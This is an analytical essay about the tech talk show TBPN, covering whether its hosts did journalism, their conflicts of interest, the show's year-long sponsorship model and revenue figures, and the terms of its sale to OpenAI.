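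## Whether TBPN was journalism, and how independent it was

Coogan and Hays got interviews that reporters wanted and covered much of the same news, but they didn't claim to be reporters. During the countdown to a broadcast in July 2025, Coogan shouted to Black that they were "either journalists or analysts or comedians or...something else" and would figure it out over the next five years.

### What the hosts said they were

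Hays told Black that the show provided commentary and analysis, "a layer over the true journalism". Abruscato gave Television Academy a similar reason for passing exclusive news to newspapers before discussing it on the show, saying that their reporters ask the "hard-hitting questions".

This suits the company with the news, which gets a story and a friendly interview, and TBPN doesn't have to check the news itself. But TBPN leaves the hard questions to others, so viewers who see only the interview won't hear them.

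The show sometimes broke news anyway. Travis Kalanick announced Atoms there, and reporters then covered it. Play Podcasts lists an "exclusive interview" on July 3, 2025, with Soham Parekh, the engineer who had been working for several startups at once. The hosts got it the day after they first discussed him on the air. He spent about half an hour on the show, admitted what he had done, blamed money troubles and expressed regret. For the Metis List, the hosts did research and consulted experts who didn't want to be named. So TBPN did some journalism, although it had no reporters to check what guests told it.

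The hosts also started the show partly to counter the negativity of technology reporters, who Hays thought could have good intentions and still "miss the true story". Elizabeth Spiers, a media strategist who co-founded the website Gawker, told Michigan Public that Coogan and Hays generally believe that most of what happens in Silicon Valley is good for society, and that their coverage reflects this. Black places TBPN in a "circular media ecosystem" that Silicon Valley produces, pays for and consumes, along with Arena, the magazine for which Coogan wrote about his working day.

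### Working from other people's reporting

Coogan told Television Academy that much of his preparation is reading original reporting in The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, The Economist and newsletters whose writers get scoops. When Abram Brown of The Information suspected that a story about reading a printed newspaper in the sauna was a joke, Coogan pointed to the Journal's front section on the table and said it was covered in sweat.

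TBPN's hosts could draw heavily on other people's work. In one early episode, they spent 41 minutes on two articles from The Information, Annie Goldsmith's profile of the reporter Taylor Lorenz and Lorenz's article about male podcasters. Coogan read long passages aloud, and both hosts kept interrupting with jokes and comments.

The segment would not have existed without Goldsmith and Lorenz, but some of the hosts' comments were useful. Lorenz had estimated that one podcaster with more than a million YouTube subscribers made about half a million dollars a year. Coogan thought this was much too low, reasoning that a channel can usually make about a dollar per subscriber. When an expert in the article said that YouTube's audience was largely male, Hays looked it up and found a site listing men as only 54 percent of adult users.

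TBPN needs only a subscription to discuss reporting that publishers paid to produce. In July 2025 Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, explained on the show how AI summaries were taking readers away from publishers. A talk show that reads out an article could also take readers away, on a smaller scale. In the Lorenz episode, however, Coogan told listeners to subscribe to The Information, and Black's experience suggests that some listeners did read the articles.

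The hosts occasionally let reporters explain their own work. Play Podcasts lists an episode in which Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, described investigating a viral Reddit post that accused food-delivery companies of unethical practices. Newton found the post plausible at first but noticed warning signs while corresponding with the supposed whistleblower, and the story turned out to be a hoax. The segment showed viewers how a reporter checks a story. It was also easy for TBPN to run, because the false accusation was against technology companies.

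### The attack on Black's article

The hosts were less generous about Black's article on Christianity in the technology industry, the subject of the 40-minute segment. *The Antichrist and the New Apostles* ran in The Information. It begins at a church service in San Francisco that Black attended as a guest of Trae Stephens and his wife, Michelle. Stephens is a partner at Founders Fund and a co-founder of Anduril. Coogan had made films about Anduril, and when the segment aired he either still worked at Founders Fund or had left fairly recently.

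Black says the article was somewhat critical of some of the hosts' friends. The only remark she quotes from the segment is Hays's line about her "literary chops", which is about her ability and doesn't identify a mistake in the article. She had reason to resent the segment, so her claim that it sent her a lot of readers is easier to believe. But a reporter also depends on her reputation among the people she covers, and the segment could have affected Black's because many of those people watched the show.

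When Hays called afterward, he compared their rivalry to professional wrestling. Coogan had made the same comparison in the Lorenz episode, saying that nobody should be "the fan that thinks it's real". Moments earlier, he had read out Lorenz's account of people publishing her personal details and sending armed police to her home on false pretexts, and had condemned this as "playing dirty", so he knew that hostility toward reporters could have real consequences. Wrestlers also agree on the story in advance, but Hays explained the rules to Black only after the episode came out.

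### Augustus Doricko and the Texas floods

Friends of the show could also use it to answer accusations. After the Texas floods of July 4, 2025, people on X cited a government document to suggest that Doricko's company, Rainmaker, had been seeding clouds over the flooded area. Michael Flynn, Donald Trump's former national security adviser, asked the company to respond, according to PolitiFact. Doricko replied on X that Rainmaker had last seeded clouds on July 2, more than 24 hours before the storm.

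He came on TBPN on July 7 for nearly half an hour. According to TBPN Digest's *Rainmaker CEO Augustus Doricko* (2025), he said that the last flight had released 70 grams of silver iodide into clouds that disappeared within hours. Science Feedback's *Texas floods not caused by cloud seeding or dam release* cites meteorologists and climate scientists who also say that cloud seeding had effectively no influence on the rainfall, which came from extremely moist air. It was reasonable to let him answer a false and dangerous rumor, whether or not he was a friend.

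Doricko also used the interview to argue against a federal ban on weather modification, proposed by Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, that would have outlawed his business. He warned that a ban could hurt farmers and leave the technology to China, and he called for transparent regulation instead. The other guests that day included the heads of two software companies, a man who finances private jets and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, but no meteorologist. A scientist could have confirmed that the rumor was false and told viewers how well cloud seeding works. Doricko had an obvious interest in presenting it favorably.

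Four days later, according to Play Podcasts, the hosts spent 15 minutes on how Doricko and Shaun Maguire had "navigated backlash". Maguire, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, had written on X that Zohran Mamdani "comes from a culture that lies about everything". Discussing the two cases together made both look like public-relations problems, even though Doricko was answering for something his company had not done, while people were criticizing Maguire for something he had written.

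### Easy questions and hard ones

Critics complained most often about the hosts' questions. The hosts asked Palantir chief executive Alex Karp about his kettlebell routine and had Satya Nadella hit a gong. Coogan replied in Television Academy that the hosts often poke fun at the industry and that the hardest questions, on technology and strategy, are "a little deeper in the weeds".

This argument has some merit. Chief executives usually have prepared answers about public controversies, and a detailed question about why they made a particular investment can be harder to deflect. Hosts who have run companies are also more likely to notice when a plan doesn't make sense.

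The hosts didn't always meet their own standard, though. They never asked Nadella about OpenAI's $250 billion cloud commitment, the kind of business subject Coogan said they were good at.

Questions about strategy also tend to be about what a company will do next, and rarely require guests to account for what they have already done. Zak Kukoff, a regular guest on the show, described this missing kind of question in July 2025, when he discussed Tucker Carlson's interview with Trevor Milton, the founder of the electric-truck company Nikola. According to Play Podcasts, Kukoff suggested that a more direct interviewer would confront Milton about specific fraud allegations.

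### "No politics"

In the Lorenz episode, Hays reminded listeners that "we don't talk about politics or social issues on this podcast". Within minutes, he and Coogan were discussing how the Trump and Harris campaigns had used podcasts. Hays's line was a joke that later became a working rule, but the show still covered plenty of politics.

TBPN's July 2025 episodes, as listed on Play Podcasts, covered subjects including Trump's tax and spending bill, tariffs and Elon Musk's plan for a new party. The hosts also interviewed a candidate for the California State Assembly. Kukoff appeared at least four times that month, and one listing gave his title as "Washington correspondent". While he explained Washington to viewers, he worked for Lewis-Burke Associates, a government-relations firm that is paid to influence federal policy.

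The hosts mostly avoided arguing for one party or candidate. That left them free to discuss weapons as technology, as they did in a segment on Fury, a drone that Anduril designed to fly alongside piloted fighter jets. Fury is impressive engineering and a reasonable subject for a technology show. But only governments buy such aircraft, and how much a weapon should be able to do without a human is a political question. Leaving out politics therefore helps Anduril, because it also leaves out many of the objections to the company's work.

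Defense executives were also regular guests. Over two days that July, the hosts interviewed the heads of Hadrian, which makes parts for weapons and rockets; Chariot Defense, which supplies battlefield power systems; and Regent, which was developing an electric sea vehicle with military uses.

Hays was more openly sympathetic to David Sacks, the investor who served as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. After The New York Times published a critical story about Sacks's potential conflicts of interest in November 2025, Hays said it was hard to argue for an adviser with no expertise in those industries unless one opposed them altogether, according to Black.

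Few people would disagree, but the story was about conflicts of interest. An adviser can know an industry well and still sell his investments in it or stay out of decisions that affect them. Hays may have found the argument persuasive because it also works as a defense of TBPN, whose hosts knew the industry well for much the same reason that they had a stake in it. Black calls conflicts of interest "a feature, not a bug" of their show.

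### Disclosure

The hosts disclosed many of their interests. In the Lorenz episode, Coogan said she had interviewed him for her article. Later, Hays criticized startups that raise money to buy accounting firms and automate them. He then praised a company that was building an accounting business from scratch, and said he had invested in it. Listeners could treat his opinion with appropriate skepticism, but he disclosed the investment only after spending some time explaining why the other approach was likely to fail.

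Other disclosures were clear only to people who already knew the hosts. In the same episode, Coogan defended the startup investor Y Combinator and pointed out that it had funded "a nicotine pouch company in 2018". He almost certainly meant Lucy, but he didn't say that it was his company.

Coogan's nicotine business mattered more on July 17, 2025, when the hosts spent about 46 minutes on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of products from Juul, the e-cigarette maker, according to Play Podcasts. It was the longest news segment in the broadcast. Coogan co-founded Lucy, which also sells nicotine, so he had a direct interest in how the government treats such products. Black visited that day and describes tins of Lucy's pouches on the hosts' desk. The tins made Coogan's interest clear to regular viewers, but they also gave Lucy free advertising.

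### Rival guests and criticism of AI

Hays told Black that TBPN aimed to be the "Switzerland of technology" and that it often had competing companies and funds on the same episode. The guest lists support this. On July 16, 2025, for example, partners from Founders Fund, Coatue and Sequoia, which compete to invest in startups, appeared one after another.

Rivals who appeared on the show did not necessarily disagree. The three venture firms on the Figma broadcast two weeks later were also competitors, but they had the same reason to celebrate. Having competitors on the show stopped one firm from controlling the conversation, but it did less to represent people who objected to something the whole industry was doing. Most of the guests that month were founders, investors or technology employees.

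By November, Hays was tired of outsiders describing the show as two men who just say "Tech good!" He told Black that the hosts felt responsible for calling out the big players, "even the players that come on our show". The hosts were talking more about inflated valuations, jobs lost to AI and chatbot-induced psychosis, in which long conversations with a chatbot seem to feed a person's delusions. They also criticized the industry's eagerness to move into adult content and gambling.

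Some of this had begun months earlier. In July 2025 the hosts spent ten minutes on antisemitic posts by Grok, Musk's chatbot. The next day the researcher Joel Becker explained a study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI. A 26-minute segment on July 17 was about whether AI was causing "crashouts", slang for breakdowns. On July 28 Anton Troynikov, a co-founder of the AI database company Chroma, spoke about "LLM psychosis" for half an hour and said developers needed to build in safeguards.

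Those four segments totaled about an hour and a half in a month with more than 60 hours of broadcasts. The hosts surely raised doubts at other times too, so the real share was higher, but criticism was still a small part of the show that summer. Their views on adult content seem to have changed. On July 16 they had spent 20 minutes making the best case for Grok's vulgar anime mode, though they may have been arguing a position they didn't hold. As for gambling, Polymarket, where people bet on real-world events, sponsored the show.

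### Independence from an owner

Jim Cramer, who works for a Versant-owned network, said that Coogan and Hays were "not owned". This was true until April 2026, as TBPN had no parent company and had not raised money from investors. No executive or venture fund could tell the hosts to drop a subject.

Coogan was less independent for about the first six months because Founders Fund still employed him. The hosts also owned the show and had their own investments, so they could favor their interests without anyone telling them to.

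Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, told Michigan Public that media outlets started by technology companies and investors advance the goals of "their owners and sponsors". Before the sale, TBPN mainly had to worry about its sponsors. Afterward, OpenAI was both its owner and a sponsor, and by July 2026 TBPN (2026) was listing OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, among its sponsors.

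### Independence from sponsors

TBPN was only partly independent of its advertisers. It had 15 sponsors by the end of July 2025, so it could probably have survived losing one of the smaller ones. But the hosts both sold advertising and covered the news, jobs that newspapers usually give to different people. They worked advertisements into their conversation, and Black lost count of how often they asked whether she had considered switching to Ramp.

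Sponsors also appeared as guests. Executives from Ramp, Vanta and Figma, all sponsors at the time, were on at least four of the 22 weekday broadcasts in July 2025. Eric Glyman, Ramp's chief executive, spoke for 28 minutes on the day his company announced a $500 million investment that valued it at $22.5 billion, and the episode's listing on Play Podcasts shows that the hosts put this news first in the title. An investment of that size in a well-known startup would be news on any business program, but it might not have been the main headline on a show that Ramp didn't sponsor.

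TBPN covered Ramp's competitors even though Ramp sponsored the show. The January 22, 2026 episode of TBPN (2026) opened with an advertisement for Ramp and also covered Capital One's deal to buy Brex, Ramp's main rival. This is fairly weak evidence of independence, because ignoring a deal of that size would have embarrassed a business show. A better test would be how the hosts handled a damaging story about Ramp itself.

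Any company that appeared on the show might also later become a sponsor. In July 2025 the hosts interviewed the heads of Cognition, an AI coding company, and Windsurf, the rival it was buying. Cognition later appeared in the list of sponsors for a Christmas episode, though this doesn't suggest that the July coverage was for sale.

### Independence from guests

The hosts depended most on their guests. They could risk annoying one company because plenty of others wanted to come on, but they couldn't easily risk annoying the whole industry, since they needed several people from it every day and still hoped to book five more of the Magnificent Seven chief executives. An interview show has much less to offer without interviews, whereas a newspaper can still write about a company that refuses to talk to it.

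Coogan and Hays had more freedom in the opening conversation because they didn't need anyone else's cooperation to hold it. The segments on Grok's antisemitic posts and on "crashouts" both came before the day's first guest.

Guests, sponsors and friends were often the same people. On the day of Black's visit, Hadrian's founder, Chris Power, came on to announce a $260 million funding round that Founders Fund helped lead. After the show, while the hosts were looking for a larger gong, Coogan said a "Hadrian gong" would make a great sponsorship. Hadrian had already looked into making one, but the gong was too big for its machines.

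## How sponsors paid for the show, and why the founders sold it

Advertising was part of TBPN's look and humor, and Hays sold it by the year. At an Axios event in December 2025, he said he had wanted predictable revenue, so he told every advertiser that he and Coogan were building "a kind of Formula One team".

TBPN offered sponsors much the same deal as Formula One, where a sponsor usually pays for at least a season and appears at every race. "Every sponsor is in every episode, all the clips," Coogan said at the event, according to Net Influencer's *Creator-Led Tech Show ‘TBPN’ Nearly Sells Out 2026 Ad Inventory*. TBPN kept its sponsors' logos on screen during the conversation, so people who had never watched the broadcast could see them in clips. On an ordinary podcast, the host reads an advertisement during a break, and people who see only a one-minute clip miss it.

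Day Job, a creative agency in Los Angeles, helped design the show's branding. Its co-founder Rion Harmon described the plan as a "cacophony of logos" and said it was funny to be "overly sponsored". This was good for business because TBPN's regular viewers could enjoy the number of advertisements as part of the joke, where viewers usually just put up with them.

TBPN also sold category-exclusive sponsorships, so each sponsor was paying partly to keep its direct competitors from advertising on the show for a year. TBPN could still sign many companies because it seems to have defined the categories narrowly. Its sponsors in late 2025 included three companies that might sell to the same engineering manager: Linear, which helps software teams plan their work; Graphite, which helps them review code; and Cognition, whose AI writes code.

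The show had room for all its sponsors. Reading a 20-second advertisement for each of 25 sponsors would take just over eight minutes, less than a twentieth of a three-hour show.

### Why it suited business software

At the Axios event, Hays said that a single advertisement won't persuade a company to buy a million dollars' worth of software. Several people usually have to agree on a purchase that large, and they may have to wait for a contract with another supplier to run out. A sponsor that viewers hear about every weekday for a year is more likely to come to mind when the time comes to decide.

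Such companies also need few new customers to justify the expense. A sponsor that spent $1 million on TBPN could bring in the same amount from 20 new customers paying $50,000 a year each, or one for every 10,000 people in the show's intended audience of 200,000. A soft-drink company would have to sell hundreds of thousands of extra cans, and TBPN's audience was too small for that.

The subjects that kept TBPN's audience small also attracted the buyers sponsors wanted to reach. In The Publish Press' *TBPN’s 9 Lessons From Turning a Niche Livestream Into a 9-Figure Exit*, Coogan says an interview with a young company that makes human-resources software will never get millions of views, but that TBPN's viewers love it. Some of those viewers presumably buy that kind of software.

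The early sponsors sold mostly to consumers, though. One early set of TBPN show notes names seven sponsors, of which only Ramp and the billboard-advertising company AdQuick sold mainly to businesses. The others were Eight Sleep, which makes high-tech mattress covers; Wander, which rents out expensive vacation homes; Bezel, a marketplace for luxury watches; the investing app Public; and Polymarket. Black observes that Ramp, Wander and Bezel all target a small technology elite, so even the consumer brands wanted customers with money to spend.

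By late 2025, TBPN's show notes listed 22 sponsors. All seven early sponsors were still there, and the 15 new ones all sold software or AI, mostly to other companies. They included Figma; Vanta, which helps companies prove that their data is secure; Attio, which keeps track of customers; and Numeral, which handles sales tax. Google's Gemini was the best-known newcomer. By the Super Bowl in February 2026, the list had passed 25 and also included Shopify and Plaid, which connects financial apps to bank accounts.

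The show also covered some of its sponsors, such as Figma, Ramp and Google. A year-long contract gave the hosts some protection, since a sponsor that disliked a segment would have found it harder to leave immediately, though it could still choose not to renew.

### How much the sponsors paid

TBPN was a private company and didn't publish accounts, so its revenue figures come from the company itself or from reporters' sources. The figures for 2025 are fairly consistent. The description of The Grill Room's *The $5M TBPN Playbook* (2025), an October podcast interview with the hosts, puts advertising revenue at roughly $5 million. The Wall Street Journal had reported a forecast of about the same amount, and the company repeated the figure after the year ended.

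The hosts first aimed to triple that to $15 million in 2026. By April 2, TBPN was on track for more than $30 million, "according to the company", and was profitable with 11 staff, the Journal reported (quoted in Roush, 2026, *OpenAI has acquired TBPN tech news show*).

Semafor reported a price of $87,000 a month for each sponsor, or just over $1 million a year. Twenty-nine sponsors paying that much would bring in about $30.3 million a year, which closely matches the later projection. But sponsors can't all have paid that much in 2025, because five paying it for a full year would have brought in $5 million, and TBPN had 15 by the end of July.

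| Annual revenue | Number of sponsors assumed | Average payment per sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million (2025) | 15 | About $28,000 a month |
| $15 million (first target for 2026) | 25 | $50,000 a month |
| $30 million (company's projection for 2026) | 29 | About $86,000 a month |

The first row is only a rough guide, because sponsors joined throughout the year and some paid for only part of it. Even so, the average payment must have risen steeply if the company did reach $30 million. Prices probably also varied between sponsors. Ramp, which had sponsored the show since its early days, may have paid a different price from a company that joined in 2026. The $87,000 figure is therefore more likely to be an average or a recent price than what every sponsor had always paid.

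It is harder to say when the company overtook its $15 million target. Hays said in December that he had nearly sold out the advertising for 2026. If 25 sponsors had already agreed to pay $87,000 a month, he had more than $26 million in contracts and the target was out of date. Yet The Ankler still reported in mid-March that the hosts planned to triple their revenue that year. Tripling $5 million gives $15 million, so either they were counting from a higher base or the larger projection was very new. The company also had a reason to be optimistic about its revenue on April 2, because people were about to compare it with the price OpenAI had paid.

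### The cost of reaching each viewer

Advertisers usually compare prices by the cost of reaching a thousand people. If TBPN made 250 shows in a year and each had 50,000 viewers, the shows drew 12.5 million views in total. Dividing $5 million by that number gives 40 cents a view, or $400 per thousand, without counting clips. The true figure for 2025 was probably higher, since The Ankler reported the 50,000 average in March 2026 and the audience had been smaller for much of 2025.

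TBPN's $400 per thousand looks very expensive, at nearly seven times what OpenAI was charging for advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions* reports that OpenAI's price was $60 per thousand, which it compares to the price of advertising on NFL broadcasts.

However, the $400 is the total from all the sponsors, while ChatGPT's $60 is the price of one advertisement. With 15 sponsors, each paid about $27 per thousand viewings, less than half the ChatGPT price. Each also got a logo on the screen and repeated mentions by the hosts, who were better known to founders than an actor in a commercial would be.

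By the same calculation, the show would be less of a bargain for sponsors in 2026. Revenue of $30 million and 70,000 viewers an episode would come to about $1,700 per thousand viewings, or $59 for each of 29 sponsors, almost exactly the ChatGPT price. With the roughly 20,000 views an episode that Ryan Broderick found for Garbage Day, each sponsor would have been paying more than $200 per thousand.

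Counting clip views would lower all these numbers, possibly by a lot. But someone who notices a logo for a few seconds while scrolling through X is worth much less to an advertiser than someone who hears Coogan recommend the product. Whether the sponsors overpaid depends mainly on how many sales they made, and a company selling million-dollar contracts could pay a very high price per viewer and still profit. Advertisers kept signing up, which suggests they at least expected the ads to work.

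### Growing without investors

By the autumn of 2025, the business needed more attention than Hays could give it between broadcasts. TBPN hired Dylan Abruscato as president on September 15, mainly to help triple advertising revenue. In Sundberg (2026), *TBPN's president on the future of the show*, Abruscato says he sent Hays an unsolicited message in 2021 and that they had worked together nearly every day since. He had interned in advertising sales at NBC News long before he ran partnerships at HQ Trivia.

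TBPN sold nearly all its advertising a year ahead, so it knew what it would earn. But it couldn't earn much more from the show until contracts came up for renewal, unless it found new categories to sell. It needed other sources of income, and in January 2026 it signed with CAA, the Hollywood talent agency, to expand into licensing, touring and other new business.

The hosts decided against launching more shows, the most obvious way to grow. "We're not a network," Hays said at the Axios event, despite the name. He mentioned Dave Portnoy, the founder of Barstool Sports, whose presenters had left after he built them up. Networks used to keep their talent because making and distributing a program was expensive, he said, but now anyone could open a laptop and start. His reasoning was sound, but the decision left almost everything TBPN sold dependent on two men who were already on the air for 15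 hours a week.

Their best-known marketing was a 15-second Super Bowl advertisement, which they bought only for the Bay Area. Adler reports in *Tech Podcast TBPN Secures Regional Super Bowl Ad Slot* that it cost less than $50,000, while national spots sold for up to $10 million. At the rate Semafor reported, one sponsor's payments covered that cost in less than three weeks. Abruscato arranged the advertisement through contacts from his three years at NBCUniversal. He said working in advertising sales had taught him which questions to ask and which slots to request.

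TBPN's three-person production team made the advertisement, which ran during a football game. It showed clips of Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Alex Karp, Mark Cuban and Marc Andreessen, then the logos of organizations that had appeared on the show, arranged to form TBPN's branding. Hays called it a way to give something back to the guests. He also said it was "optimized for shareability" and that he expected millions of views on X and elsewhere. The show had used the same tactic with its printed posts.

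TBPN operated without outside investors. In 2025 Hays told Abram Brown of The Information that he and Coogan could raise about $15 million within an hour, adding, "And I believe that it would destroy us." He later said that whenever they discussed raising money, they couldn't think of a way to spend it that would improve the show for its 200,000 intended viewers. Investors would also have expected rapid growth, and the easiest way to grow quickly would have been to make the show less specialized.

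### Why the hosts changed their minds

Hays had been just as doubtful about selling. He and Coogan told Black that they had met with most of the major television networks. They had no plans to sell, because they thought selling had spoiled other independent podcasts. Hays said he couldn't imagine a sale "that doesn't make the content worse" and that they wanted to do the show indefinitely. Vanity Fair published the profile on January 8, 2026, 12 weeks before OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN.

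Hays may have made the remark some time before it appeared, since Black began her reporting in the summer of 2025. OpenAI made the first approach, early in 2026. Gold and Stelter's *OpenAI isn’t just buying a podcast*, for CNN, reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, led the effort. This fits what Coogan said on the air on the day of the sale. He called it a "plot twist" and said he had not expected it, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*. There is no sign that the hosts were looking for a buyer when they talked to Black.

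OpenAI and the hosts later gave two main reasons for the sale. The first was money for expansion. Simo told OpenAI's staff that the company would help TBPN grow, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said it would provide resources to help the show reach more people.

This is hard to reconcile with what Hays said about investors. If he and Coogan really couldn't think of a use for $15 million, they didn't need OpenAI's money either. Both can be true only if Hays meant the daily broadcast and OpenAI's money was for the rest of the business, such as the tours that TBPN had signed with CAA to develop. A tour could serve the same 200,000 people without changing the show much. But Lehane told CNN that he wanted to take the hosts' ideas to "bigger and bigger audiences", while Coogan had written weeks earlier that 10 million subscribers would mean something had gone badly wrong.

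The other reason was influence. In a statement published with OpenAI's announcement, Hays said he wanted to move "from commentary to real impact" in how people around the world get and understand AI. He said Altman and the OpenAI team had impressed him with their openness to feedback. A statement released by the new owner was unlikely to include any doubts about the sale. But the ambition was probably real, since a founder who has spent 18 months talking about his industry's most important companies might well want to work inside one.

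Neither reason answers Hays's original objection that a sale would make the content worse. One possible answer is that a television network would have needed the show to make money, and might have pushed for a larger audience or shorter interviews, while OpenAI could leave the format alone because it wanted something else from the deal. CNN compares OpenAI to RCA, which created NBC in 1926 partly to sell radios. But OpenAI, unlike a television network, was one of the companies TBPN discussed nearly every day. Inabinet immediately pointed out that OpenAI's competitors might stop coming on the show.

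Hays later gave a more practical account of the negotiations. "Companies are bought, not sold," he told The Publish Press, meaning that founders who look for a buyer seem needy and get a worse price. He and Coogan had expected to make the show for 30 years and didn't need to sell. By this reasoning, the doubts he had expressed to Black also helped in the negotiations, whether or not he intended that.

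### The price

Neither company disclosed the price. The Financial Times reported a price in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires tech industry podcast company TBPN* (2026) attributes to a single source. Lehane declined to comment on the price. The Publish Press, which interviewed the founders on stage, calls it a nine-figure sale, meaning at least $100 million. The broad range is therefore fairly reliable, but the $200 million in the title of the Marketing School episode is no better than a guess.

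A price between $100 million and $300 million would be 20 to 60 times TBPN's 2025 revenue, but only about three to ten times the $30 million the company projected for 2026. The second comparison is fairer to OpenAI, since buyers pay for what they expect a company to earn, though it relies on nine months of revenue that TBPN had not yet received. Shontell (2026), in *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*, calls the price a huge multiple and thinks the founders timed their exit perfectly. She compares the sale to AOL's $315 million purchase of The Huffington Post, which persuaded investors that online media could be a serious business.

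The money was surely one reason the hosts sold, although they said less about it than about their mission. If the price was $200 million and TBPN could keep half of its $30 million revenue as profit every year, earning the same amount would have taken more than 13 years. During that time, Coogan and Hays would have had to keep hosting three hours a day, hold on to their sponsors and hope that technology news stayed as interesting. The show had no outside investors, so they presumably received most of the proceeds. Coogan had told Black he would be shocked if the show didn't account for 90 percent of their income or net worth within a few years, and the sale probably made that true sooner than he expected.

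OpenAI could easily afford it. That same week it announced a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion, so $200 million was less than 0.2% of the money it had just raised. Shontell notes that OpenAI also had no chief communications officer, because Hannah Wong had left earlier in the year, and that it had struggled with its public image for more than a year. Simo was overseeing communications herself. In a memo to staff, she praised the hosts' marketing ideas and said she wanted to use their talent "outside of the show". Mike Isaac, who had profiled the hosts for The New York Times, called the purchase "a marketing expense".

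OpenAI paid $200 million for TBPN, or about $18 million for each of its 11 employees. Some of OpenAI's own employees reportedly thought the news was an April Fools' joke. TBPN's revenue and 70,000 livestream viewers don't explain the price well. It makes more sense if OpenAI thought Coogan and Hays could improve its reputation among the people who build AI products, invest in them and decide which ones to use.

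The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* raises another possibility, that the deal was simply a favor between old friends, but the evidence for this is thin. CNN and Fortune both describe Simo as the person who pushed for the purchase, and OpenAI had obvious business reasons to want the hosts. Altman had been an early investor in Soylent, and Coogan said on the air that he and Altman had known each other for about 13 years, which must have made it easier for the two sides to trust each other.

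### The terms

Coogan, Hays, Abruscato and the rest of the team joined OpenAI's strategy organization, where they report to Lehane. The hosts would continue to make the show and also help OpenAI with marketing and communications. Lehane told CNN that their skills would be useful as the company built "our own franchises and our own channels".

OpenAI promised that TBPN would still choose its guests and control its programming and editorial decisions. Abruscato told Sundberg, who had thrown a party with the hosts the previous summer, that the agreement contains a clause called "Commitment to Editorial Independence". Coogan said on that day's show, "We can say whatever we want because we're live." Altman wrote on X that he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI, and that he would probably help by making the occasional stupid decision.

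Lehane defended the clause by arguing that the show would be more effective if people recognized it as independent. In Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026), he presents TBPN as an alternative to Elon Musk's X. OpenAI had a reason to leave the hosts alone, because executives and founders would soon lose interest in a show that read out the company's press releases. But by the same logic, the independence was meant to make the show more useful to OpenAI.

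A contract can stop an owner from vetoing a guest or cutting a segment, but it can't do much about hosts who discuss OpenAI on the air in the morning and help improve its image in the afternoon. Neither Simo's memo nor Abruscato's answer to Sundberg explains who would decide whether OpenAI had broken the clause. Martin Peers of The Information thought the promise of independence was irrelevant because he couldn't imagine TBPN doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI under any owner.

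The last important term was that TBPN would wind down its advertising business, the Journal reported. This removed one conflict of interest, because the hosts would no longer depend on income from companies such as Ramp. It also dealt with the awkward presence of Google's Gemini, which The Next Web (2026) still listed as a sponsor on April 3. Google was unlikely to want its logo on a show owned by its main rival. If TBPN treated AI models as a single category, Gemini's contract should also have kept OpenAI from advertising on the show at all.

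OpenAI was therefore willing to give up more than $30 million a year, if the company's projection was right, and to pay for the staff and studio. The show notes still listed some sponsors in July, however.
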